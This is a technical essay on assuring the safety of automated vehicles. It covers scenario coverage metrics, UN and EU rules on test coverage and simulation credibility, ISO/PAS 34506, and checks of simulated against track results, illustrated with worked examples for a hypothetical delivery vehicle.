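Under ISO 34502, engineers first set safety test objectives. An objective can be a maximum rate of undesired behaviour or a model driver like the one in UN Regulation 157. Engineers then specify the relevant scenario space, which contains the situations the system can encounter given its domain and its own manoeuvres. They can use traffic recordings, accident and insurance data, and expert knowledge to set the parameter ranges.

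Next, engineers look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. The parked van is one, because it hides the pedestrian. A scenario with at least one risk factor is a critical scenario. According to the standard, several mild factors can add up to a severe case, such as snow, poor light and a car cutting in aggressively. Engineers must also add scenarios until the set sufficiently covers the whole space, including parts where they don't suspect any danger. Finally, they choose concrete values and assign each scenario to at least one suitable platform: a simulator, a test track or a public road.

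This process was not written for town streets, so the manufacturer of the delivery vehicle could use it but could not claim that the standard covers its case. The manufacturer would also have to decide what "sufficiently" means, since the steps give no percentage.

ISO 34505 starts from the scenarios and leads to test cases. A scenario describes only what happens. A test case also records why engineers run it, where, and what result they expect. ISO (2025) lists the characteristics that a test case needs, among them the six in this table:

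| Field | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Unique identifier | PED-VAN-0417 |
| Test objective | Show that the vehicle stops for a pedestrian who was hidden until 12.5 m ahead |
| Inputs | The concrete scenario, the road file and the software version |
| Steps | Bring the vehicle to 40 km/h, release the pedestrian, record until the vehicle has stopped or passed |
| Platform | Software-in-the-loop simulation |
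| Expected result | d(t) stays above 0 for 3 s |

Engineers can rank test cases by how often the scenario occurs, how critical it is and how complex it is. As the contents list of ISO (2025) shows, after a run they compare the specified test with the one that took place, check whether the simulation was valid, and consider how often the tested situation occurs in reality. The first check would catch the late trigger. If the log shows that the pedestrian stepped out at 12.0 m, the run is no evidence about 12.5 m.

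The last step is to evaluate the coverage of the executed tests. ISO 34505 has only recommendations for this step, whereas it has requirements for the neighbouring ones, so a manufacturer could follow the standard without measuring its test coverage.

### What a coverage figure measures

Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, so readers can't interpret a figure such as "98% coverage" unless the manufacturer specifies the set.

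Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that have at least one test. Full coverage shows that engineers haven't forgotten a requirement, but the tests may still be easy. If the only requirements are that the vehicle must stop for pedestrians and must not brake hard without a reason, two easy tests give 100%.

Coverage of parameter ranges is the share of values that occur in at least one test. Ten tests can cover every value in the logical scenario above if the first test uses the first value of all six parameters, the second test uses the second value, and so on. But these tests miss most combinations of values, such as the smallest pedestrian walking out in front of the fastest vehicle.

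Coverage of combinations avoids this. Six parameters with ten values each have a million combinations. At 10 s per run, a thousand simulators working in real time could try them all in less than three hours. With ten parameters, the same simulators would need more than three years.

Engineers therefore often settle for covering every pair of values. For any two parameters there are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, and one test can include only one of them, so at least 100 tests are necessary. The same tests can serve the other parameters at the same time. Six parameters form 15 couples, which makes 1,500 pairs of values in all, and each test includes 15 of them. (The sets that software generates are usually somewhat larger than the minimum, because the pairs rarely fit together without overlap.)

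| Every one of these occurs in a test | Fewest tests | A failure that the tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 | The network misses children at dusk |
| Pairs of values | 100 | The network misses children at dusk in heavy rain |
| Triples of values | 1,000 | The same, but only when they run |
| All six values together | 1,000,000 | The network misses children who carry umbrellas |

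A set of 100 tests contains at most a tenth of all triples, so it will probably miss the failure in the second row. Pairwise testing works well if most failures depend on one or two conditions, as engineers have found in much conventional software. That assumption is optimistic for a neural network, whose output depends on all the pixels together.

Even complete coverage of the combinations would not show that the function works between the chosen values. Some combinations are also more informative than others. In 17 of the 100 pairs of vehicle speed and distance, the pedestrian appears so close that the vehicle would hit them even if its brakes took effect within 0.4 s. With the same braking delay, the vehicle would stop less than a metre from the pedestrian in only four pairs. A minimal set of 100 tests would contain each of these four pairs once, so the other 96 tests would reveal little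 about a small delay in detection. Search algorithms can concentrate the tests near the limit at which the vehicle can just stop in time.

Coverage of real-world exposure weights each condition by how often it occurs on the road. Suppose 90% of crossings take place in dry weather and the manufacturer tests only those conditions. It has covered one of the ten rain values, which is 10% of the range but 90% of the exposure, and it will be tempted to publish the second figure. If the network never fails in dry weather but misses 2% of pedestrians in the rain, the vehicle fails in 2 of every 1,000 crossings, which is twice the target, even though it passed every test. Exposure figures are useful for deciding which gaps to close first, but they are a poor reason to leave a gap open, because failures may be concentrated in rare conditions.

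### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 185, due to take effect in January 2027, makes coverage part of approval. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions. Foretellix sells coverage measurement software, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding, but the passages it quotes are fairly clear.

The manufacturer must describe how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures. In its safety case, it must explain how the selection provides "reasonable coverage of the ODD [operational design domain] and its boundaries" and which "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge this coverage. Assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case. According to an annex, manufacturers can measure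 coverage by the scenarios used in the tests and by the abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them. The second measure matters because a vehicle might complete every pedestrian scenario at 10 km/h without demonstrating that it can brake from 40 km/h.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal blog article, likewise expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis for reasonably foreseeable conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the parallel Global Technical Regulation 26 calls for the same kinds of evidence.

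The passages that Foretellix quotes contain no minimum percentage; the manufacturer proposes its own metric and target. This was deliberate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, presenting the rules in March 2026, explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The rules can therefore cover vehicles as different as a robotaxi and a delivery cart. But, as with the thresholds under ISO/PAS 8800, two manufacturers can both report success when one has tested far more than the other.

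Guidance for assessors is meant to limit this freedom. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed evaluating coverage by operating environment, driving ability, type of scenario and compliance with road rules, and by how these interact. According to a footnote reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), none of the four can robustly document coverage alone. In a companion proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but drops references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. Without such methods, an assessor has little basis for rejecting a number that seems low.

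Another proposal would let the authority or its technical service identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor could also vary the tested scenarios, including at and beyond the edge of the operating domain. This is probably the most useful of the proposals, because the manufacturer would not be the only one choosing which situations to test.

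The UN has not yet settled how to describe an operating domain. GlobalAutoRegs lists this among the topics for a second phase of the UN work, along with systems in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. Until the UN does settle it, "reasonable coverage of the ODD" depends on wording that each manufacturer chooses.

### Conditions that no parameter describes

Suppose a pedestrian wears a coat printed with a photograph of a brick wall, and the network classifies the coat as part of the building behind it. None of the six parameters describes clothing. If the simulator has twenty outfits, none printed with bricks, the manufacturer can run all one million combinations without finding the fault. The tests would also miss a fault caused by a water drop on the lens smearing the pedestrian's outline, unless somebody has modelled such drops.

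Engineers can add a clothing parameter once they know about the problem, but clothing has no natural scale. Ten coats do not represent all coats in the way that ten evenly spaced speeds can reasonably represent the speeds between them. The differences that affect the network's output may also be ones that people hardly notice.

Adding the parameter also lowers the coverage figure. Suppose the manufacturer has covered all 1,500 pairs, with every pedestrian in the same grey coat. It now adds clothing as a seventh parameter with ten values. There are now 2,100 pairs, of which the old tests cover 1,560, so coverage falls from 100% to 74%, even though the vehicle hasn't changed and the engineers know more about its risks. A manufacturer that never thought about clothing can still report 100%, so an assessor who rewards high percentages favours manufacturers that list fewer parameters.

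The scenario analysis in ISO 34502 covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but deliberately excludes a machine-learning algorithm's limits in classifying what it detects. This keeps the analysis independent of how a particular system works, so engineers and regulators can reuse it for other systems. The standard leaves classification limits to a separate analysis of the system itself, under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. An assessor who sees a complete ISO 34502 scenario catalogue should therefore ask for that analysis too.

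### Can engineers cover what is not on the list?

Critics correctly object that coverage of a list doesn't measure what the list omits, and raising the percentage doesn't solve this problem. Engineers can only try to reduce the number of omissions and estimate how much they matter.

A finite scenario list can cover more situations if its entries are written more broadly. DGITM (2025) considered the opportunities and risks of finite lists and chose functional scenarios because they are abstract enough to help cover the scenario space. It also aimed to go beyond collisions between two vehicles and include diverse vulnerable road users and complex scenes with many people. Such a list could easily include "a pedestrian in unusual clothing", but a simulator needs specific clothing, and whoever specifies it has to decide again what to leave out.

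Experts can also start with the system and ask what would confuse it. People who know that the network relies heavily on the outline of the legs would think of long skirts, wheelchairs and pushchairs. Random testing, which ISO 34502 suggests to support the argument about unknown hazards, can find combinations that no expert would have proposed. However, the software only draws from parameters that engineers have defined, so it can find the running child in heavy rain but not the brick coat.

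Field data can reveal conditions that nobody imagined. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN regulators plan to work in 2027 on provisions for exchanging scenario-relevant information, which might allow one manufacturer to learn from another's near miss. But if a vehicle saves a clip only when its network detects a pedestrian, it won't record the network's worst failures, when it misses a pedestrian entirely. To capture these, the manufacturer needs an independent trigger, such as a second type of sensor or a human observer. Even then, engineers learn of the hazard only after people have been exposed to it.

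Recordings also allow an estimate of how much is still missing. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

`P(new kind) ≈ kinds seen once / observations`

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded crossings into kinds and find 30 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next crossing will be of a new kind is about 30 / 10,000, or 3 in 1,000. If hazardous crossings are equally varied and the vehicle fails in a third of those of a new kind, these failures alone reach the target limit of 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer would have to collect more data or show that the network handles new kinds of crossing well.

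The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the crossings. If they file every coat under "adult pedestrian", the brick coat does not count as a new kind and the formula gives a reassuringly small number. The estimate also assumes that future crossings will come from the same mixture as the recorded ones, but recordings from July, however many there are, will contain few winter coats. Ordinary crossings are quick to collect but may be less varied than hazardous ones. A fleet of 1,000 delivery vehicles that each meet five hazardous crossings a year would need two years to record 10,000 hazardous crossings.

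## Credibility of the virtual test environment

Even well-chosen scenarios prove little if the simulator models braking incorrectly. The third premise of the safety argument is therefore that the virtual test environment is trustworthy for how the manufacturer uses it.

### Fidelity, accuracy, validity and credibility

Fidelity is how much of the real world's detail a simulator reproduces. Accuracy is how close its results come to the true values. A simulator is valid if it is accurate enough for a stated purpose, and credible if people have good grounds for believing it is valid.

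The manufacturer of the delivery vehicle could buy a photorealistic simulator whose brake model assumes a deceleration of 10 m/s², when the real vehicle manages only 8 m/s². From 40 km/h, the simulated vehicle would stop in 10.6 m instead of 12.2 m, so it would pass a test with a pedestrian 11 m ahead, whom the real vehicle would hit. The simulator would return 10.6 m every time, so its results would be precise, meaning repeatable, but wrong.

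A second simulator produces no images. It represents pedestrians as upright boxes and passes their exact positions to the braking software, but its brake model is accurate to within a few centimetres. Unlike the photorealistic simulator, it is valid for testing whether the software brakes early enough once it has a pedestrian's position. It cannot test whether the network recognises pedestrians in the rain. Euro NCAP, a programme that rates the safety of new cars, allowed similar simplifications in an early draft of its protocol for virtual crash-avoidance tests. Manufacturers could assume perfect perception and simplify the vehicle's dynamics, as long as the model kept the characteristics that mattered in the test scenarios.

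Credibility is harder to define because it depends on people as well as on the simulator. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) adopts a definition of credibility as the quality of eliciting belief or trust in the results. It concludes that credibility cannot be produced objectively, although engineers can support it with arguments about validity. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue et al., 2026) defines it as a stakeholder's degree of confidence in a product for a specific purpose, "based on established independent evidence". The second definition suits certification better because it requires independent evidence, whereas under the first, persuasive marketing material could make a simulator credible. An accurate simulator can also lack credibility, for example if the engineers who compared it with track tests have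 left the company and nobody can find their records.

### The EU framework

The European Commission's regulation of 2022 on fully automated vehicles sets out how to assess credibility in Annex III, Part 4. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended it, left that part unchanged. Part 4 names five properties of a simulation:

| Property | What the regulation asks | A question about the delivery vehicle |
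|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are the risks? | Can it show a pedestrian half hidden by a van? |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce the target data? | Does the simulated vehicle stop where the real one does? |
| Correctness | How sound and robust are its data and algorithms? | Does the program solve the braking equations properly at every speed? |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | Would a new engineer know in which conditions the rain model is unreliable? |
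| Fitness for purpose | How suitable is it for the operating domain and the assessment? | Is it suitable for town streets at dusk? |

Authorities cannot measure most of these properties directly, so they examine factors that contribute to them: how the manufacturer manages the simulation, who works on it, how well the manufacturer has described it, where its data come from, and what verification, validation and uncertainty analysis have shown. The result is an envelope, the range of conditions in which the tool may support the assessment. If the evidence covers rain of up to 5 mm/h, simulated runs at 9 mm/h fall outside the envelope, even if the vehicle's operating domain includes such rain.

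The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written guidance on Part 4 for manufacturers and authorities. The guidance explains that the framework doesn't rely solely on comparison with physical tests because any such comparison has a limited scope and real-world data are hard to obtain. Evidence that a simulator was built and used well gives an assessor some reason to trust it in the many situations that nobody has checked physically. This evidence is indirect, however, and a careful team can still make a wrong assumption.

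### Management, staff and data

The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to the version and set-up it came from. Otherwise, an engineer might correct the brake model but unknowingly submit results from the old version.

The people who validate the simulator and the people who run tests with it need documented training. If the authority finds the team inexperienced, it can ask why the manufacturer trusts the team's expertise, but the regulation forbids it to replace the manufacturer's judgement with its own.

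Data pedigree is a record of the data behind the simulator. The manufacturer documents which measurements it used, whether they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and how it adjusted the model's parameters until the results agreed with the measurements (calibration). The JRC points out that a model cannot be more faithful than the knowledge of the real system it is based on. If the test track equipment always records the vehicle half a metre ahead of its true position, calibration will build this error into the simulator.

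The manufacturer must also keep records of the simulator's output. If simulated pedestrians move partly at random, the manufacturer must state how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly, usually by storing the random seed.

The JRC suggests scoring several of these factors from 0 to 4, on scales that come from NASA. At level 1 for input data, the manufacturer knows where some of the data came from and can trace them informally. At level 4, it can trace all of them to the real system and state their accuracy, precision and uncertainty. The scale for new releases is less convincing because a simulator nearly identical to its previous version gets the highest score. A manufacturer that replaces a bad brake model with a good one therefore scores lower than one that keeps the bad one. Assessors would do better to treat a low score on that scale as a reason for new tests than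 as a sign of poor quality.

### Description and criticality

The manufacturer then describes the whole toolchain. It states what each model leaves out, why the omission is acceptable, and how closely simulated and real results must agree for the test objective. For the delivery vehicle, it might state that the simulation assumes a flat road and new tyres. Both assumptions limit what the tests can show. Worn tyres, for example, lengthen the stopping distance.

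A criticality assessment determines how much scrutiny each model or tool needs. It considers how badly people could be hurt if the tool were wrong and how strongly its results influence the automated driving system. The regulation takes this approach from the car industry's rules on qualifying software tools. The assessment sorts models and tools into those that need a full credibility assessment, those that need one if the assessor thinks so, and those that need none. The delivery vehicle's camera and brake models belong in the first group. A model of pedestrians on the far pavement might belong in the second, and a program that chooses the colours in a report might belong in the third.

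### Verifying the code and the calculation

Part 4 divides the verification of the simulator into code verification, calculation verification and sensitivity analysis. Code verification checks the logic for flaws. For example, a brake model that subtracts 8 m/s from the speed every second will make the vehicle roll backwards after it has stopped, unless the model has a rule for standstill. Manufacturers must test a wide enough range of inputs to find such behaviour.

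Calculation verification estimates numerical errors, which arise even in flawless code. Suppose the simulator treats the speed as constant within each time step. If it uses the speed at the end of the step, which is the lower one, the vehicle covers too little ground. The braking distance from 40 km/h should be 7.72 m:

| Time step | Computed braking distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 7.44 m | −0.28 m |
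| 0.025 s | 7.58 m | −0.14 m |
| 0.01 s | 7.66 m | −0.06 m |

The error halves when the step halves, as it should if the program is correct. The regulation lists this check, called convergence analysis, as a suitable technique, along with comparison with exact solutions. With the longest step, the error of 0.28 m would equal most of the 0.34 m by which the vehicle stopped short of the pedestrian in the 12.5 m scenario. Part 4 requires numerical errors to stay small enough not to affect validation, but sets no numerical limit.

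### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs and parameters that affect the result most. The simplest method is to vary one value at a time and see how the result changes. Raising the vehicle's speed by 10% adds 2.1 m to the stopping distance of 12.16 m. Lowering the deceleration by 10% adds 0.86 m, and lengthening the delay before the brakes take effect by 10% adds 0.44 m.

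The manufacturer must show that it has found the most critical parameters and calibrated them robustly. It should also consider how accurately it knows each value. A 1% change in speed has a larger effect than a 1% change in any other parameter, but a good sensor measures speed to within 1%. Deceleration is much harder to determine accurately because it depends on tyres, load and road surface.

### Validating against the real vehicle

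For validation, the manufacturer first chooses what to compare. The regulation suggests single values such as a detection rate, quantities that change over time such as speed, and the timing of events such as the start of braking. The manufacturer then needs a measure of how well the two sets of data agree and a threshold that the measure must meet.

Several metrics are better than one, because errors can cancel each other out in a single metric. For example, a simulator might apply the brakes after 0.3 s instead of 0.4 s but decelerate the vehicle at only 7 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². From 40 km/h it gives a stopping distance of 12.15 m, within a centimetre of the real vehicle's. From 20 km/h it gives 3.87 m, although the real vehicle needs 4.15 m. An engineer who compared only stopping distances from 40 km/h would approve the simulator, but a plot of speed against time would reveal both errors.

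The manufacturer may validate individual models, the vehicle model with its environment, the sensor model with its environment, or the integrated system. Part 4 permits "one or more" of these, so validating the parts alone can be enough. The authority must assess the documentation and may carry out physical tests of the complete tool. It is a large, separate question whether good agreement in such tests carries over to other situations, especially with simulators that learn from recorded drives.

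### From an error to a safety margin

In the last step, the regulation requires the manufacturer to identify uncertainty in the input data, the parameters and the structure of the model, and to trace its combined effect through the toolchain to the result.

Here are invented uncertainties for the delivery vehicle, each expressed as one standard deviation:

| Quantity | Value | Uncertainty | Effect on stopping distance |
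|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 11.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.18 m |
| Delay before the brakes take effect | 0.4 s | 0.02 s | 0.22 m |
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² | 0.29 m |

If the three are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

`√(0.18² + 0.22² + 0.29²) ≈ 0.41 m`

The JRC describes the Monte Carlo method for larger simulators with no simple formula. Software runs the simulation many times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain parameter. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty.

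In this example, the manufacturer has also braked the real vehicle on a track and found that it travels 0.3 m further than the simulated one on average. To cover 95% of cases, it adds 1.645 standard deviations to this systematic error:

`margin = 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.41 ≈ 0.97 m`

In simulation, the vehicle must now stop at least 0.97 m short of the pedestrian. The run it had passed with a margin of 0.34 m no longer counts as a pass.

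Improving the model does not necessarily help a run meet the requirement. Suppose engineers discover that real brakes take 0.05 s to reach full force, while the simulated ones reach it at once. Correcting this adds 0.28 m to the simulated stopping distance but removes the same amount from the required margin, so the run is still 0.63 m short of the requirement. However, if the vehicle passes parked vans at 38 km/h, it stops 1.31 m before the pedestrian and meets the requirement.

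The manufacturer could also reduce the uncertainty itself. Part 4 calls for separating aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and is irreducible, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More track tests would improve the estimate of the average deceleration, but some roads would still be more slippery than others.

This distinction also affects how large the margin should be. If the 0.41 m came entirely from variation between one stop and the next, a 95% margin would leave the vehicle hitting the pedestrian in up to 1 of every 20 runs that only just passed. If every crossing were as tight as this one, the target of 1 failure in 1,000 would require a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, or about 1.55 m, and the vehicle would have to slow to 37 km/h. The regulation requires "proper safety margins" that depend on the uncertainty, but it does not prescribe a confidence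 level.

### The handbook and the missing thresholds

All this evidence goes into a simulation handbook, which the manufacturer delivers with the matching release of the simulator and its data and keeps up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The JRC expects the handbook to include at least a description of each simulation, its input and output data, an interpretation of the results, and conclusions. The authority can audit the manufacturer by examining these documents, running physical tests, or both.

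Part 4 gives no figure for an acceptable error. The manufacturer sets the tolerance, justifies it and shows that the simulator meets it. A manufacturer could allow simulated and real stopping distances to differ by up to 10%, measure a difference of 8%, and truthfully report a successful validation. But 8% of 12.16 m is 0.97 m, nearly three times the gap in the 12.5 m scenario.

The JRC defends the absence of thresholds by arguing that virtual test environments vary too much to set meaningful ones for every combination. This is a good argument against a universal threshold in metres or per cent, because an error that is harmless when a vehicle parks at walking pace on an empty site may be fatal on a crowded street.

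This argument is weaker against a rule that links the tolerance to the tests. Regulators could require the margin of every simulated pass to exceed the demonstrated error and its uncertainty, with a stated level of confidence, whatever the vehicle or simulator. Manufacturers could still use crude models, but they would need to pass by a wider margin. At present, an authority has to make this connection itself by comparing the validation results in one part of the handbook with the narrowest passes in another.

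### What the UN rules change

The UN rules follow the same general approach, but their legal force differs:

| Document | What it applies to | Force of its credibility provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Binding requirements |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance, with a human driver who remains responsible | Mostly recommendations |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Binding duty to show that test environments are credible |
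| Draft UN guidance | UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart | Explanation without new duties |

Much of Annex 5 of UN Regulation 171 matches the EU text almost word for word, with "should" in place of "shall", but some differences are more substantial. The EU regulation requires enough validation scenarios for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" in other scenarios, which no finite set of tests could guarantee. The UN version calls only for enough scenarios to give confidence that the toolchain will do so, which more accurately describes what validation can achieve.

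Regulation 171 also includes an example matrix for the criticality assessment. One axis shows how much the simulation influences the assistance system, and the other how serious the consequences of a decision would be. Manufacturers may adapt the matrix to their own case, so they keep their discretion. However, the UN text is more specific than the EU one about disagreements between simulated and physical results. The assessor may ask for virtual or physical tests to be repeated, and the manufacturer has to explain why the results differ.

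Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. The provisions go back to earlier UN guidelines. In July 2024, a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs set out to turn those guidelines into regulatory text.

A European Commission proposal for interpreting Regulation 185, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, as long as these stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This condition is sensible, but assessors may want to test at or beyond the edge of the operating domain, where a manufacturer is least likely to have validated its simulator. They would have to do many of those tests physically.

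The draft guidance on Regulation 185 covers credibility frameworks for simulation and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, introduces no new obligations. It will probably arrive late, since UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible date for the vote, two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

Regulators also want to use virtual testing under other vehicle regulations. Up to 55 people attended a workshop on this in May 2026, and most wanted to start from the text of the automated driving regulation. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists what they still had to agree on, including uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills of auditors. The EU regulation leaves most of these matters to the manufacturer's judgement.

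### ISO/PAS 34506

Until October 2026 there was no international standard for judging a virtual test environment as a whole. ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October, establishes a scheme for qualifying environments used to evaluate automated driving systems. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to ISO (2026), the document contains criteria and procedures for both open-loop and closed-loop testing. ISO's description of the draft gave model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop testing as examples, with a possible extension to tests that include the real computer or vehicle.

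Highways News reports that qualification takes place at three levels: the environment's performance, the process by which its developers built it, and the way people use it. For the delivery vehicle, checking only one level would not be enough. Engineers might tune a simulator until it reproduces twenty track tests perfectly. Its performance would look excellent, but an assessor who examined the development process could discover that the team had used the same tests for tuning and validation. Even a well-built, accurate simulator can mislead if somebody uses it for icy roads when its developers validated it only on dry ones.

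The scheme grew out of research by WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, and the Canadian transport ministry, Transport Canada, which funded the work. Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, selected safety metrics and developed a method for measuring how well virtual results represent real ones. The method accounts for the operating domain and the test objective, so its result applies to a specific use of a simulator rather than to the simulator in general. The team checked the method against physical tests at Transport Canada's test centre and derived a qualification procedure from the findings.

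At that point, they did not yet know whether others could reproduce the approach, so they planned a pilot study to find out. The following year, WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023) recommended a qualification process for virtual test environments on land, at sea and in the air. Siddartha Khastgir of WMG and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada then led the ISO project together. The standard therefore has a basis in physical tests, but the people who developed the method also led the work to standardise it, so results from other laboratories would be especially valuable.

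Manufacturers can use an environment's qualification as supporting evidence under Regulation 185, but the regulation's own requirements still apply. The standard does not evaluate the automated driving system, so a vehicle can fail every test in a fully qualified environment. It also does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as those of a camera or a vehicle's dynamics, so the manufacturer of the delivery vehicle has to validate its brake model by other means.

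### Credible parts and a credible whole

The second exclusion is relevant to an objection to credibility frameworks in general. Barbedienne and colleagues, from the French research institute SystemX and companies including Renault and Stellantis, argue that an assembled simulator can be unfit for use even if every part is credible. This matters because few manufacturers write a whole simulator themselves. They may buy the camera model from one supplier and the simulated road from another, write the vehicle model in-house, and connect them.

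Errors from different models can add up. If the camera model and the brake model each shorten the simulated stopping distance by 0.3 m, either error alone is smaller than the 0.34 m gap in the 12.5 m scenario. Together they amount to 0.6 m, and the real vehicle would hit the pedestrian.

Other errors appear only when engineers connect the models. For example, when the vehicle brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera tilts towards the road. The brake model's developers checked stopping distances, and the camera model's developers checked images from a level vehicle. Neither team made a mistake, but nobody has checked the camera model's images during hard braking, when the function needs them. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) lists the interactions between models among the things engineers must validate, and describes how to validate them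 as an open research question.

Barbedienne and colleagues criticize five credibility frameworks, including the EU's, for being designed for standalone models. This is slightly unfair to the EU regulation, which mentions validation of the integrated system and lets the authority test the complete tool. But manufacturers may choose to validate only the parts, so the regulation doesn't guarantee that they validate the whole system. Barbedienne and colleagues also object that the frameworks rely largely on what manufacturers and suppliers report about themselves. Suppliers often deliver models in a compiled format that protects their know-how, so the buyer can run a model but can't inspect it.

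An alternative to adding up the credibility of the parts is to ask how strongly each part affects the result that matters, and to examine the most influential parts most closely. Barbedienne and colleagues compare several methods for this. In the table, the simulator has 30 parameters and each run takes 10 s:

| Method | How it works | Runs and time on one simulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
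| Local sensitivity analysis | Change each parameter slightly from one starting point | 31 runs, 5 minutes | Misses sudden jumps elsewhere |
| Morris method | Repeat this from many starting points, here 20 | 620 runs, under 2 hours | Ranks parameters but doesn't measure their interactions precisely |
| Sobol indices | Divide the variation in the result among parameters and their combinations, here with 1,000 samples | 32,000 runs, nearly 4 days | Slow, and requires independent parameters |
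| Granger causality or lasso regression | Look for statistical links between the models' signals | 1 run, 10 s | Finds only linear relationships |

Sudden jumps are a serious problem for a neural network. If engineers reduce the contrast of the simulated images by 2%, the network may detect the pedestrian at the same moment as before, so local analysis would suggest that contrast doesn't matter. At 6% it may need two more images, which adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance. Sobol indices can capture such effects, but they require a single number as the result. The lowest distance between vehicle and pedestrian would be suitable, and the test oracle already computes it. In the simpler margin calculation above, deceleration accounts for about 51% of the variance, the delay for 30% and speed for 19%.

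If simulations are too slow to run thousands of times, engineers can train a fast approximation on a limited number of runs and analyse that instead. The conclusions are then reliable only to the extent that the approximation matches the simulations.

Sensitivity analysis measures the influence of parameters, while an assessor wants to know the influence of whole models. Researchers who study neural networks sometimes remove part of a network to see what changes. Engineers can't do this with a simulator because, without a brake model, for example, it can't compute the vehicle's new position or generate the camera image. Barbedienne and colleagues therefore propose replacing a model with a simpler or degraded one with the same connections.

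In the braking example, suppose engineers replace the brake model that builds up force gradually with the one that applies it at once, and the stopping distance changes by 0.28 m. If they then replace the detailed camera model with a basic one and the network needs two more images, the distance changes by 1.1 m. They should probably put more of their validation effort into the camera model. However, substitution measures only how much a model affects the result, and a model with a large effect may well be accurate. It also cannot detect an error that both versions share. If neither camera model includes drops of water on the lens, the comparison will not show that drops matter.

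*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* proposes assembling simulation set-ups with design contracts, which could help where models connect. In such a contract, a model's supplier states what the model assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. The camera model's contract might guarantee realistic images as long as the camera tilts by less than one degree. Software could then warn that the brake model violates this assumption when the car nose-dives during an emergency stop, provided that the supplier had thought of tilt when writing the contract.

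None of these methods derives a credibility rating for an assembly from the ratings of its parts, and Barbedienne and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to develop a complete framework. ISO/PAS 34506 instead qualifies the environment as a whole, so a physical comparison at that level can expose errors that accumulate or arise at the connections between parts. This partly answers the objection, because a manufacturer can't obtain qualification merely by collecting certificates for individual models.

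Comparing the whole environment with reality covers only the scenarios compared, and good agreement may hide errors that cancel out, as with the brakes that acted too early and too weakly. To detect such errors, engineers need evidence about the individual models, which they must get from outside the standard.

Every update raises the problem of the parts again. If the manufacturer of the delivery vehicle replaces the camera model six months after qualification, it has to decide which of its earlier comparisons still apply. Repeating all of them would be safe but expensive. Repeating only those that involve the camera requires knowing how far the camera model's influence reaches, which the methods for assemblies cannot yet fully determine.

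## Whether a simulated result holds in the real world

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that each simulated verdict would be the same in reality. Engineers test this premise by running the same scenario in simulation and physically, with the same software and test oracle.

### Counting the disagreements

A paired run has four possible outcomes. Here are invented counts for 100 paired runs of the delivery vehicle:

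| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 90 | 4 (false passes) |
| Failed in simulation | 1 (false alarm) | 5 |

Verdict agreement, the share of pairs in which the simulation and the track give the same verdict, is 95% here. That is only four percentage points higher than the 91% that a program would achieve on these runs by returning "pass" every time.

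An assessor who has only a simulated pass needs to know how likely it is to be false. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call this the false clearance risk:

`false clearance risk = P(fail in reality | pass in simulation)`

Here it is 4 / 94, or 4.3%. Engineers who use the simulator to find faults would rather know what share of real failures it reproduces. Four of the nine runs that failed on the track passed in simulation, so the simulator missed 44% of the real failures.

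Zhan and colleagues allow a third verdict, "abstain", for runs with missing or unreliable evidence, such as a camera that failed its check before the test. Testers leave these pairs out of the percentages but have to report how many there were. Otherwise they could improve their results by discarding unfavorable runs.

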